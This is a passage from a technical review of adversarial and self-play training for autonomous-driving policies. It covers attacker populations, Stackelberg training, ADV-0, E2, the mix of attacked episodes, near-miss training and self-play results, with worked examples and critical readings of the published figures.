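Suppose the attacker and the vehicle take turns updating. The attacker blocks the left, the vehicle learns to swerve right, and the attacker then blocks the right. After about 63 rounds, both are nearly back where they began. After 100 rounds, their distance from the balance point is 1.02, compared with 1 at the start. If both update at the same time, the distance grows to 1.64. Each update improves one player's result against the other's current behaviour, but the vehicle remains as exploitable as before.

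Real policies have far more than one parameter, but the problem is not limited to this example. Vinitsky and colleagues cite a 1964 result by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who showed that players in a version of rock-paper-scissors can cycle forever if they keep switching to the best reply. A developer who tests the vehicle only against the latest attacker could mistake such a cycle for progress. Testing against saved attackers from earlier rounds would expose the cycle, because the vehicle would start losing to them again.

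### Training against several attackers

The balance point in the swerving game requires an attacker that is equally likely to close either side. The usual attacker policy for continuous actions does this poorly because it draws each action from a bell curve around one average. It can push left, push right, or scatter its pushes around zero, but it cannot choose one side at random and keep pushing that way for a whole episode.

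Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained several attackers at once. Their method, RAP (robustness via adversary populations), works as follows:

1. Start the vehicle's counterpart, here a simulated robot, and $n$ attackers from random parameters.
2. Before each episode, pick one attacker at random, with equal probability.
3. Run the episode, with the attacker adding its own action to the robot's.
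4. Update the robot by PPO on all the episodes, and each attacker only on the episodes in which it took part.

If the robot overfits to one attacker, another can exploit the resulting weakness. RAP does not reward diversity and relies on different starting points and random sampling to make the attackers differ.

Robots trained against one attacker did well against it but very badly against attackers from other training runs, while robots trained against three did well against both their own attackers and those from other runs. The researchers then removed the attackers and tested the robots with altered friction on individual body parts, using eight combinations that they had not used to choose settings. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs.

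| Robot | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Four-legged ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against a population of attackers clearly helped the hopper and half-cheetah robots but made almost no difference to the ant robot. In a test with up to eleven attackers, the hopper's reward peaked at about three. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect it then declined because they kept the total amount of training constant, so each additional attacker left the others with fewer episodes to learn from. They had no firm explanation of why populations work, and these robot tests did not involve driving in traffic.

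### When the attacker wins too early

Alternating updates can also fail because the attacker learns too fast. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, simulated a vehicle that had to join a highway before its ramp ended. The attacker controlled how aggressively another car accelerated in the lane the vehicle had to enter. The attacker had a zero-sum reward and made three updates for every update the vehicle made.

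After about 20 iterations, the attacker had learned to block the lane before the vehicle could enter it. The vehicle then hit the end of the ramp whatever it did, so its reward stayed at the minimum for the rest of training. Neither player had anything more to learn, as happened with Dennis and colleagues' hopping robot.

Huang and colleagues changed both the attacker's reward and the vehicle's update. The new attacker maximises

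$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-R^V\right] + (1-\alpha)\,V^*(\psi)$$

where $R^V$ is the vehicle's return and $V^*(\psi)$ is the highest return any driver could get against this attacker. A separate policy, which trains against the current attacks, provides an estimate of $V^*$. With $\alpha = 1$ the game is zero-sum. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the attacker receives half the vehicle's regret, as in PAIRED, and gains nothing from a situation that nobody could survive.

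The vehicle's update treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. This matches how developers use a driving policy, since they fix it first and the road tests it afterwards. The vehicle, as leader, takes into account how the attacker's best response $\psi^*$ would shift. If $f^V$ is the vehicle's expected return,

$$\frac{df^V}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f^V}{\partial \theta} + \frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f^V}{\partial \psi}$$

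Ordinary alternation uses only the first term, which is $y$ in the swerving game. The second term is $-x$ when a stabilising constant in the method equals 1, so the vehicle moves by $0.1(y - x)$ instead of $0.1y$. The extra term penalises any strong preference because the attacker would exploit it. After 100 rounds, the distance from the balance point is about 0.007 instead of 1.02.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the merging car learned to enter the highway and move straight on to the far lane, away from the other car. It earned more reward than the baselines over a wide range of aggressiveness. This test changed both the attacker's reward and the vehicle's update, so it doesn't show which one mattered. When landing a simulated spacecraft with delayed controls, Huang and colleagues kept the attacker's reward fixed and varied only the update. The Stackelberg version trained more steadily than two forms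 of alternation. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 or 0.5 produced robust landers, 0.6 or 1 overcautious ones, and 0 fragile ones.

The drawback is that the second term takes a lot of computation. It requires a matrix of second derivatives, which in full would have ten billion entries for a policy with 100,000 parameters. Huang and colleagues used small networks and left less demanding approximations to later work. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) also adopted a Stackelberg formulation after finding ordinary adversarial training unstable, and reported that it improved performance under light disturbances.

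### ADV-0: an attacker that lowers the whole return

ADV-0, the method that *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* introduced in March 2026, returns to alternating updates and uses a traffic prior to restrain the attacker. The attacker tries to lower the vehicle's whole return $J$, which counts progress, speed, collisions and leaving the road. It also pays a penalty for departing from normal traffic. If $q$ is its distribution over another car's paths $Y$ in a scene $X$, and $P$ is the traffic prior, it maximises

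$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\left[-J(Y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, P)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much the penalty counts. The best distribution has an exact form:

$$q^*(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(Y \mid X)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula reweights the traffic prior to favor paths that give the vehicle a lower return. At $\tau = 0.1$, the prior determines which of two paths is more likely only when their returns are close. Suppose one path has a prior probability of 0.30 and gives the vehicle a return of 10.2, while another has a prior probability of 0.01 and gives a return of 10.0. The attacker is four times as likely to choose the first path. If the first path gives a return of 11.0 instead, the attacker is about 700 times as likely to choose the second.

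### A cheap estimate of the return

Like CAT, ADV-0 generates 32 candidate paths and compares each with the vehicle's last five drives through the scene, which avoids having to simulate every drive to find each path's true return. For each drive, it adds one point per metre of progress and 10 for reaching the destination, and subtracts 10 if the cars' outlines overlap or the vehicle strays too far from its lane. It then averages the scores. If the vehicle has not yet driven through the scene, ADV-0 first runs the vehicle once in recorded traffic.

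Suppose a path hits the vehicle after 20 metres in one earlier drive. In another, the path misses and the vehicle completes 50 metres. The two scores are $20 - 10 = 10$ and $50 + 10 = 60$, so the estimated return is their average, 35.

The estimate omits the speed bonus in the vehicle's actual reward. At ten steps a second, with speed in metres per second, that bonus is as large as the reward for progress, so the estimate gives a crash about twice its real weight relative to progress. The estimate also assumes that the vehicle would drive as it did before, whatever the other car does.

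A check against 12,800 simulated drives found that these shortcuts caused limited error. The estimate ranked two attacks correctly in 80% of cases where their true returns differed by more than 5, and it picked the most harmful of the 32 paths in 61% of cases. The next table shows the vehicle's results with different ways of choosing the path.

| Choice of path | Vehicle's return | Crashes | Other failures |
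|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.2 | 31% | 7% |
| Aimed at collisions only | 34.6 | 57% | 8% |
| Lowest estimated return | 29.9 | 51% | 21% |
| Lowest true return | 27.6 | 54% | 23% |

Attackers that targeted the whole return caused slightly fewer crashes than those that targeted collisions, but more than twice as many other failures. This supports the argument that an attacker rewarded only for crashes misses other weaknesses.

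### What the temperature does

To choose an attack for training, ADV-0 gives each candidate $k$ a probability based on its estimated return $\hat{J}_k$:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\hat{J}_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat{J}_j/\tau}}$$

Four candidates with estimated returns of 10, 10.1, 10.5 and 12 would have these probabilities:

| Estimated return | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.7% | 28.1% |
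| 10.1 | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| 10.5 | 0.5% | 25.4% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 18.9% |

This formula has no term for the traffic prior. It wouldn't need one if the 32 candidates were random draws from the prior, because common paths would appear more often. But the published settings include a threshold for discarding candidates that lie too close together, so common paths are probably underrepresented. If so, the prior constrains the choice less than it does in the theory.

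A temperature of 0.1 gave the best vehicles. Vehicles were worse as the temperature approached zero, where the attacker always chose the path with the lowest estimate, and at 5, where its choice was almost random. The paper suggests that the zero-temperature attacker overwhelmed the vehicle early in training. The table points to variety in the attacks as another explanation. At 0.1 the attacker still almost always chooses a path within half a point of the worst, so it is hardly gentler than at zero, but it can vary its choice among about equally harmful paths.

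### Labels from the current vehicle

Choosing among 32 paths stops helping once the vehicle can handle all of them, so ADV-0 also retrains the generator. After every five updates of the vehicle, it generates new candidates and scores them against the vehicle's latest drives. It then pairs paths that are more than 2 metres apart and whose returns for the vehicle differ by at least 5 points. Direct preference optimisation, which AlignADV uses to favour solvable attacks, makes the generator more likely to produce the path with the lower return in each pair, while discouraging it from moving too far from its original behaviour.

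ADV-0's labels change with the vehicle's current weaknesses, whereas AlignADV's come from a fixed expert. Suppose that early in training the vehicle earns a return of 15 against a cut-in and 30 against sudden braking. ADV-0 labels the cut-in as the better attack because it leaves the vehicle with the lower return. If the vehicle then learns to handle cut-ins and its return against them rises to 45, sudden braking becomes the better attack and the generator shifts towards it.

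One experiment compares fixed and updated labels directly. All the vehicles trained with TD3, and the numbers are averages over five test environments.

| Attacker | Vehicle's crash rate | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay (no attacker) | 34.4% | 67.2% |
| ADV-0 without generator updates | 31.4% | 69.0% |
| Generator trained once, on the initial vehicle's failures | 37.8% | 71.8% |
| ADV-0 with generator updates | 25.5% | 74.3% |

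The generator trained once had the same training budget as the updated one, but vehicles trained against it crashed more often than vehicles that had never faced an attacker. Training against an attacker specialised in an early vehicle's weaknesses was therefore worse than training without one, at least with this learning algorithm. This is the study's clearest evidence against a frozen attacker.

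### The stronger attacker trained the weaker driver

The central comparison covers six learning algorithms with five training runs each. The attack column shows how often each attacker caused a driver to crash, where the driver had been trained by reinforcement learning in recorded traffic. The other columns describe vehicles trained with each attacker and then tested in recorded traffic and against four attack generators. The heuristic attacker follows a hand-written rule that bends another car's path to intercept the vehicle.

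| Attacker | Crashes caused in the attack test | Trained vehicles' average crash rate | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 16.8% | 32.0% | 64.4% |
| Heuristic | 69.6% | 28.7% | 65.0% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 27.9% | 67.6% |
| ADV-0 without generator updates | 36.3% | 25.8% | 68.3% |
| ADV-0 | 40.7% | 24.0% | 71.0% |

The heuristic attacker caused by far the most crashes, yet the vehicles trained on it crashed more than those trained with CAT or either version of ADV-0. Even against the heuristic attacker, they crashed in 27.9% of scenarios, compared with 21.7% for vehicles trained with ADV-0. A developer who chose an attacker by its crash rate would therefore have chosen badly. The comparison doesn't show whether the vehicles did worse because the heuristic attacks were too uniform, too implausible or too often unavoidable.

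One of the four attack generators in the tests was ADV-0 itself, which could favour vehicles trained with it. Without that generator, the ranking stays the same, with average crash rates of 22.8% for ADV-0, 24.4% without generator updates, 26.6% for CAT, 27.6% for the heuristic and 30.7% for log replay. ADV-0's vehicles also completed the most of their routes, so they did not avoid crashes merely by driving too cautiously.

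The benefit of updating the generator is less certain than that of ADV-0 as a whole. Updating it lowered the average crash rate by 1.8 percentage points, but the gain depended heavily on how the vehicle learned.

| Vehicle's learning algorithm | Without updates | With updates | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.7% | 23.5% | 0.2 |
| PPO | 25.4% | 24.8% | 0.6 |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 24.8% | 23.9% | 0.9 |
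| PPO with a safety constraint | 25.3% | 23.6% | 1.7 |
| SAC | 24.3% | 22.5% | 1.8 |
| TD3 | 31.4% | 25.5% | 5.9 |

TD3 accounts for more than half of the total reduction. The other five algorithms average a reduction of about one point, less than the typical variation between training runs. The experiment with fixed labels also used TD3, so it may overstate how much a frozen attacker would hurt other learners.

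Updating the generator also slows training. A million training steps took 5.9 hours with generator updates, 4.5 hours without them and 4.0 hours with CAT. None of the five longer runs collapsed, and each lasted two million steps.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also tested the vehicles in unusual recorded scenes, such as close calls and hard braking. When the surrounding cars could react, vehicles trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63.5% of drives, compared with 83.0% after training with CAT and 89.5% after training with log replay. These results are useful evidence because the scenes involved no generated attacks. But each category contained only about 16 to 37 scenes, and near misses exclude collisions. The study does not report a collision rate for this test.

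### What the theorems assume

The study proves that an idealised version of ADV-0 converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In the proof, each round of updates shrinks the value function's error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error halves within about 69 rounds. The traffic-prior penalty prevents the endless circling seen in the swerving game.

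The proof assumes that the attacker finds its exact optimum and the vehicle improves its policy exactly. It also includes the penalty in the vehicle's objective and lets the attacker choose again in every state. The program leaves the penalty out of the vehicle's reward and has the attacker choose one path per episode from 32 candidates, using estimated returns. The theorem gives some support for the design but doesn't guarantee that the program converges.

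A further theorem concerns the real world. If $J_{\text{real}}$ is the vehicle's expected return on real roads and $J_{\text{att}}$ its return under attack,

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{att}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of any state and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker has moved from the original generator. The proof treats that generator as an accurate model of real traffic. This is most doubtful for rare and dangerous behaviour, which the theorem is meant to cover.

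The bound is also extremely loose. In the longer runs, the generator had drifted by 0.27. If that number is the divergence in the formula, the amount subtracted is

$$\frac{1.414 \times 0.99}{0.01} \times \sqrt{0.27} \times V_{\max} \approx 73\,V_{\max}$$

Even if $V_{\max}$ were only 50, roughly the return of a good drive in these experiments, the theorem would guarantee only a return above about −3,600. Every policy already meets that bound, because no policy can score below $-V_{\max}$, which here is −50. The guarantee would be informative only if the divergence were below about 0.0002. The evidence that ADV-0 improves driving therefore comes from the experiments.

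### E2: attacks that adapt without retraining the generator

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, published another way of following the vehicle in April 2026. Their method, E2, generates traffic with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until realistic movements remain. The model itself stays frozen. E2 adapts by observing how the current vehicle drives through a scene and steering the denoising towards a crash with it:

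1. Simulate the scene once with ordinary traffic, and find the cars that repeatedly come close to a collision with one another.
2. Use a small language model to discard cars that could not plausibly affect the vehicle, such as parked ones.
3. Plan a rough chain of interactions, in which a distant car may disturb a nearer one that then threatens the vehicle.
4. Blend this plan into the traffic partway through the denoising.
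5. At each step, push the selected cars towards a crash, and push all the cars towards obeying physics and traffic rules.

An intensity setting $\eta$ controls how hard E2 pushes towards the crash. Each training round generates new attacks on the current vehicle, then updates its policy. The intensity rises each round, which should keep the attacker from overwhelming a weak vehicle at the start.

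Guo and colleagues used the attacks to improve a planner that follows the lane network by fixed rules. On the scenes used for tuning, its failure rate fell by 100% at an intensity of 1 and by 42.8% at an intensity of 2. On separate test scenes, it fell by between 30% and 37.5%. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to new scenes, but much of the gain at the lower intensity was specific to the tuning scenes.

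These are relative changes, and Guo and colleagues do not give the number of crashes. A fall from eight crashes to five would be a 37.5% reduction. They also tested the planner with the same attack generator they used to tune it. They mention a grid search over settings, so the planner may have improved by getting better settings for its rules instead of by training a network. They did not tune a second planner on attacks generated only once, which would have shown whether updating the attacks each round caused the improvement.

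The effect on comfort is hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues report that mean acceleration changed by −97.9% and −130.9% on the test scenes and conclude that the planner became more cautious there. But the size of an acceleration cannot fall by more than 100%. If the numbers instead measure improvement, as the description of the results suggests, the negative values would mean that the planner accelerated about twice as hard as before.

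## Deciding how much of the training should be attacks

Even when the attacker keeps improving alongside the vehicle, the developer still has to decide how many training episodes should contain an attack. Sharif and Marijan kept their attacker at the junction throughout retraining, whereas CARRL draws half of each training batch from attacked steps. A vehicle trained only on attacks may forget how to drive in ordinary traffic, or may become so cautious that it stops making progress.

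### Forgetting and over-caution

Let $p$ be the share of training episodes that contain an attack, and let $J_{\text{ord}}$ and $J_{\text{att}}$ be the vehicle's expected returns in ordinary traffic and under attack. Training then maximises

$$J(\theta) = (1-p)\,J_{\text{ord}}(\theta) + p\,J_{\text{att}}(\theta)$$

With $p = 1$, the first term disappears. Ordinary driving and driving under attack depend on the same network parameters, so an update that improves driving under attack can make ordinary driving worse, and nothing in the training corrects this.

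In a simple invented example, the policy has two parameters. Moving them in the direction (1, 0) improves ordinary driving fastest, and moving them in the direction (−0.5, 1) improves driving under attack fastest. The table shows the effect of moving them by 0.1 times the weighted average of the two directions.

| Share of attacks | Change in ordinary return | Change in return under attack |
|---|---|---|
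| 0% | +0.100 | −0.050 |
| 25% | +0.063 | −0.006 |
| 50% | +0.025 | +0.038 |
| 75% | −0.013 | +0.081 |
| 100% | −0.050 | +0.125 |

Both returns improve only if attacks make up between 29% and 67% of the training. In a real network, the width of this range depends on how much the two tasks conflict. If they did not conflict at all, any mixture would improve both.

The vehicle can become over-cautious even if it forgets nothing. In the earlier junction example, waiting is worth 0 and crossing is worth $5 - 15q$, where $q$ is the share of crossings that end in an unavoidable crash. Suppose the attacker makes 60% of crossings end that way, and the vehicle cannot tell in advance which junctions contain an attacker. If a share $p$ of episodes contain an attack, then $q = 0.6p$. When every episode contains an attack, crossing is worth −4 and the vehicle learns to wait. When a quarter of them do,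 crossing is worth 2.75 and the vehicle learns to cross. Waiting becomes the better choice once attacks exceed about 56% of episodes. Mixing in ordinary traffic therefore limits the harm from unsolvable attacks, although it doesn't help the vehicle learn more from them.

Forgetting and over-caution look different in test results. Forgetting raises the crash rate in ordinary traffic and usually lowers route completion too, because a crash ends the drive. Over-caution lowers route completion while the crash rate stays level or falls. Vehicles trained on the hand-written attacks that Zhang and colleagues compared with CAT fit the over-caution pattern. They crashed less in recorded traffic than vehicles trained on log replay but completed less of the route. The clearest case of forgetting comes from games, where Gong and colleagues' humanoid robots became worse against ordinary opponents after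 retraining.

A real car can become too cautious even when it is trained without an attacker. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a policy learned to turn left at a T-junction while keeping its distance from other cars. A constraint based on the other cars' predicted movements kept it from colliding during training. After about 7,000 training iterations, the policy had stopped coming within 10 metres of other cars, distances of around 20 metres had become more common, and it ran out of time more often. The added caution could not be detected from the collision count, which was zero throughout.

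Besides mixing in ordinary episodes, another way to protect against forgetting is to penalise the vehicle for departing from its original behaviour, as Kuutti and colleagues did. But this penalty also discourages useful changes and preserves any faults in the original policy.

### Near misses as well as crashes

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's test track Mcity, describes a related difficulty that he calls the seesaw problem. Developers find a failure and train the vehicle on variations of it, but later another side of the same failure appears, or a new one. They could then design a new neural network, which is slow and expensive, or change the training data, where the usual instinct is to add more crashes.

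In a 2026 *Nature Communications* study, Liu's group and researchers at Tsinghua University argued for a different mixture. They found that training works better with both crashes and near misses, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. A near miss shows the vehicle getting through a dangerous situation, and near misses occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated tests.

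Including near misses should matter partly because of how the advantage is calculated. Suppose a vehicle has a near miss in each of 1,000 dangerous merges, for a return of 0 each time, and crashes in one more, for a return of −10. If the training program keeps only the crash and estimates the average return from that data, the average is −10 and the crash has an advantage of 0. The vehicle learns nothing from it, just as it learns nothing from an unavoidable crash. With the near misses included, the average is about −0.01, so the crash has an advantage of about −9.99 and each near miss has a small positive one. Crash-only data also encourages over-caution, because it makes merging look as if it always fails, when it fails once in 1,001 attempts.

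The group calls its approach dense learning, after a vehicle-testing method that Feng, Sun and colleagues presented in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). That method deletes the uncritical states from a recorded drive and joins the critical ones. A drive of 1,000 steps with critical moments at steps 300 and 900 becomes a sequence of two steps, so the learning signal passes directly from one moment to the other. This reduces the gradient noise that Liu and Feng attribute to uncritical samples. For training, Liu's advice amounts to counting successful escapes as critical, along with failures. The researchers released their code in 2024 as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"*.

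University of Michigan Engineering reports a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance at Mcity, but doesn't define safety performance or name the baseline. A picture caption in the same announcement says "up to 90%". The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars* repeats the number, also without a measure. If it refers to the crash rate, the vehicle had one crash for every ten before, but it could also be a score on a selected set of dangerous encounters. Neither announcement gives a result for a vehicle trained on crashes alone, so the improvement can't be attributed to the near misses. Both also mention a figure of 99.9%, which refers to the test miles saved by the group's earlier work.

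A developer can apply the same idea to a trained attacker through its reward. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) rewards the surrounding cars for producing near misses and trains them together with the vehicle, using Pinto and colleagues' scheme. The reward is designed to give the vehicle a useful gradient from both collisions and safe drives. The surrounding cars became gradually more aggressive during training, and the vehicle improved.

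### Varying the share from 0 to 100%

In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of the mixture on UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive, three end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images into a planned path. They reconstructed recorded street scenes in 3D and inserted an extra car. They then searched for a path on which this car would hit the vehicle if the vehicle moved as it had in the recording.

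The program also tried escapes for the vehicle, combining changes of speed with sideways movements. It kept an attack only if at least one escape stayed on the road and avoided both the attacker and the surrounding traffic. Checking the surrounding traffic as well as the attacker reduced the share of attacks without a known escape from 15.0% to 1.0%. The models then learned by imitating a safe path rather than by reinforcement learning.

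Xie and colleagues fine-tuned each model on mixtures with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% adversarial data. The 0% mixture used re-rendered versions of the original scenes, so that the rendering itself could not explain a difference. The adversarial training set has 549 attacked scenes, plus enough unaltered scenes to match the 700 in the original set. If the 100% mixture is this set, only about 78% of its scenes contain an attack.

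The first test was open-loop, meaning that a program checked each model's three-second plan for collisions but the car never carried it out. With no attacks in training (0%), the models' collision rates were 19.1% to 21.4% on the adversarial test set and 1.7% to 2.2% on the original one. All three did best on the adversarial set after training at 100%, which cut collision rates by a relative 12.10% for UniAD, 8.63% for VAD and 12.45% for DiffusionDrive. These cuts amount to roughly two percentage points and leave rates between about 17% and 20%. Training on attacks could also reduce collisions on the original test set, so these models showed no general sign of forgetting.

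In closed-loop tests, where the car carries out its plans in the simulator HUGSIM and each plan affects what happens next, all three models instead got their best driving scores after training with 25% or 50% adversarial data. UniAD's score rose from 0.331 at 0% to 0.413 at 25%. A plan that avoids an attacker for three seconds can still leave the car badly placed for what follows, and a model trained on many attacks may brake or swerve where there is no danger. Either would explain why more attacks helped in one test and not in the other, but the driving score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

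The closed-loop test had only ten scenarios, so a single one going from almost complete failure to a good drive would be enough to produce UniAD's whole gain of 0.082. The agreement among the three models makes a moderate share of attacks more believable, but it doesn't establish that 25% or 50% is right. The attacks also targeted the vehicle's recorded movement and did not adapt to the model being trained. The best share might be smaller with an adaptive attacker, because more of its attacks would find a weakness.

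A second comparison shows that adding unusual scenes to the training data can reduce the vehicle's progress. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a driving system from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, in which a camera-based model learns to copy paths from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's team trained one version on 100,000 real scenes and another on the same scenes plus 237,000 simulated ones, so that unusual situations made up about 70% of the data. The test, NAVSIMv2 navhard, scores the plan first in the original scene and then in versions where the vehicle's position has shifted.

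| | Real scenes only | With simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No-collision score, original scenes | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Progress score, original scenes | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| No-collision score, shifted scenes | 90.5 | 94.6 |
| Progress score, shifted scenes | 81.2 | 76.2 |
| Combined score | 51.5 | 57.1 |

The extra scenes made the model safer in the difficult stage and slower in both. In the original scenes, it made less progress without avoiding more collisions, as a slightly over-cautious model would. This would be a good trade for most developers, given the higher combined score. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture, because the simulated scenes also more than tripled the amount of data. Those scenes also didn't come from an attacker.

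The developer can also do the two kinds of training one after the other. In a September 2026 talk summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger reported on World Engine, which first trains a model on recorded driving and then improves it by reinforcement learning in reconstructed dangerous scenes. The second stage reduced collisions by 45%, a gain that would otherwise have taken about 14 times as much recorded data. The summary doesn't include results for progress in ordinary traffic, which would show whether the model had forgotten some of its ordinary driving or become too cautious.

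### Training without any attackers

In training without attacks, such as self-play, no road user is rewarded for causing a crash. Self-play uses one policy to control many cars at once and rewards each car for its own driving. A car gains nothing by ramming another, because the crash lowers its own reward too. The policy learns from every car's experience, so the traffic improves along with the vehicle.

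Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this on a very large scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight GPUs. The policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. At an average speed of 30 km/h, that would be about 6,100 years of driving, which one such machine could simulate in about six days.

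The cars in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* differed in vehicle type, how tightly they could turn, and how closely they followed traffic laws. Self-play can produce dangerous encounters without an attacker, because everyone drives badly early in training and some drivers still break the rules later. But these encounters do not target the policy's weaknesses and become rarer as the policy improves, so Gigaflow compensates with a large volume of simulated driving.

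The result was a single policy trained without any human driving data. It outperformed the best earlier systems on three benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo's recorded scenes), although those systems had trained specifically for the benchmark they were tested on. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to drive well without a learned attacker. It is weaker evidence about how the policy would handle deliberate attacks, since none of the three benchmarks includes an opponent that learns to exploit it.

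Other groups have found the result hard to match. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on the map of a real city, but the policies fell short of Gigaflow on CARLA and in Waymo's scenes. They traced the gap to policies exploiting a loophole in the reward at traffic lights and having no incentive to stop at stop signs. More practice would not correct such faults, and neither would an attacker unless its attacks made the policy do worse when it broke the missing rule.

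Xiaomi's team found a similar trade-off with red lights. A penalty for running them lowered the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six of the policy's nuPlan scores fell, because the benchmark does not count red-light violations. The team's main results come from a policy trained without this penalty.

### Conventions and the variety of roads

A policy that has only driven with copies of itself may also develop habits that human drivers don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human traffic. The model serves much the same purpose as the traffic prior in CAT, except that it restrains every driver instead of one attacker.

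*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used recorded human driving to make the policy drive more like a human. The table shows its results in traffic that follows a simple rule for speed and distance.

| Maps used in self-play | Human driving data | Collisions | Collisions that were the vehicle's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 46.6% | 42.8% |
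| 10 | 30 minutes | 36.6% | 33.1% |
| 10 | 3 hours | 39.8% | 37.3% |
| 100 | none | 34.6% | 28.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 22.4% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 25.5% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | none | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| 50,000 | none | 7.6% | 3.8% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data helped considerably, more than adding three hours did. But increasing the number of maps from 100 to 1,000 reduced collisions by 24.5 points, twice as much as adding half an hour of human data at 100 maps.

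This matters for studies of learned attackers, which often use few scenes, such as the roughly 400 behind the CAT and AlignADV results. If their vehicles depend on variety to a similar degree, training on more roads without an attacker might prevent some of the same crashes as attack training. This is tentative because the simulators and learning methods differ, but log replay on several thousand scenes would still be a useful baseline for any attacker.

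### A few braking cars at Xiaomi

Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning policy, DriveRL, trains with almost no attacks. By default, only the vehicle learns. The other cars replay recorded traffic in half of the training worlds and follow a simple rule in the other half. The training ran 196,608 worlds in parallel on 96 graphics processors for about 21 hours. If every world ran for its full 22 seconds in each of the 2,400 updates, the policy gathered about 330 years of driving.

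The only attack is hand-written. At the start of a scene, each car directly ahead of the vehicle has a 3% chance of becoming a braking candidate. At every step, five times a second, a candidate has a 5% chance of braking hard until it stops. Nearly every candidate eventually brakes, since the chance of never braking in 110 steps is $0.95^{110}$, or 0.4%. Sudden braking is rare in the recordings, and this rule adds a small, steady amount of it regardless of which situations the policy handles poorly.

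The team also tried self-play, in which the policy controlled up to ten other vehicles. The scores are averages over six nuPlan tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the vehicle learns | 93.01 |
| Self-play | 93.11 |
| Self-play with three kinds of disturbance | 92.29 |

The disturbances were gaps in the recorded history of the traffic, noise in the car's dynamics, and the braking rule. Together they lowered the score slightly, but the table doesn't separate their effects or measure whether the policy became better at handling sudden braking. Self-play itself made almost no difference. Xiaomi's team attributes this to the benchmark, which doesn't reward a policy for dealing well with drivers who respond naturally, because its other cars replay recordings or follow a rule.

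The company instead trained the policy for its small test fleet of real cars with self-play on its own driving logs, because simulated cars that replay recorded driving or follow fixed rules do not react to the vehicle as people do. It also varied the simulated conditions widely and mixed in the imperfect outputs of the cars' perception system. The team demonstrated the policy on a crowded city road but reports no crash rate for the fleet.

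### Self-play and learned attackers on equal terms

None of these results shows whether a developer should use a fixed amount of computing for self-play or for a learned attacker. On nuPlan's Val14 test with reacting traffic, DriveRL scores 94.25 and Gigaflow 93.80, but the two policies had different training data and hardware, and neither trained against a learned attacker. Xiaomi's own comparison is between self-play and training in replayed and rule-following traffic. It is also unequal, because the self-play version ran a quarter as many worlds for twice as many updates.

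UncArms comes closer, because it adds probing cars to ordinary self-play. These cars made the policy better at reaching its goal on unfamiliar roads but did not clearly reduce collisions. However, the probing cars shared a policy with their targets, whereas attackers like those in VCAT and ADV-0 are separate learners with their own rewards.

Total computing time, including updates to both the driving policy and the attacker, is a fairer basis for comparing self-play with attacker training than the number of simulated worlds or the vehicle's driving time. In Xiaomi's self-play, up to eleven cars in each world contribute experience to the driving policy. When one vehicle meets one attacker, only the vehicle's half of the experience trains that policy, so self-play would have far more data to learn from with the same number of worlds. A limit on the vehicle's own driving time would leave out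 the computing needed to train the attacker.

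## Testing whether the vehicle became safer

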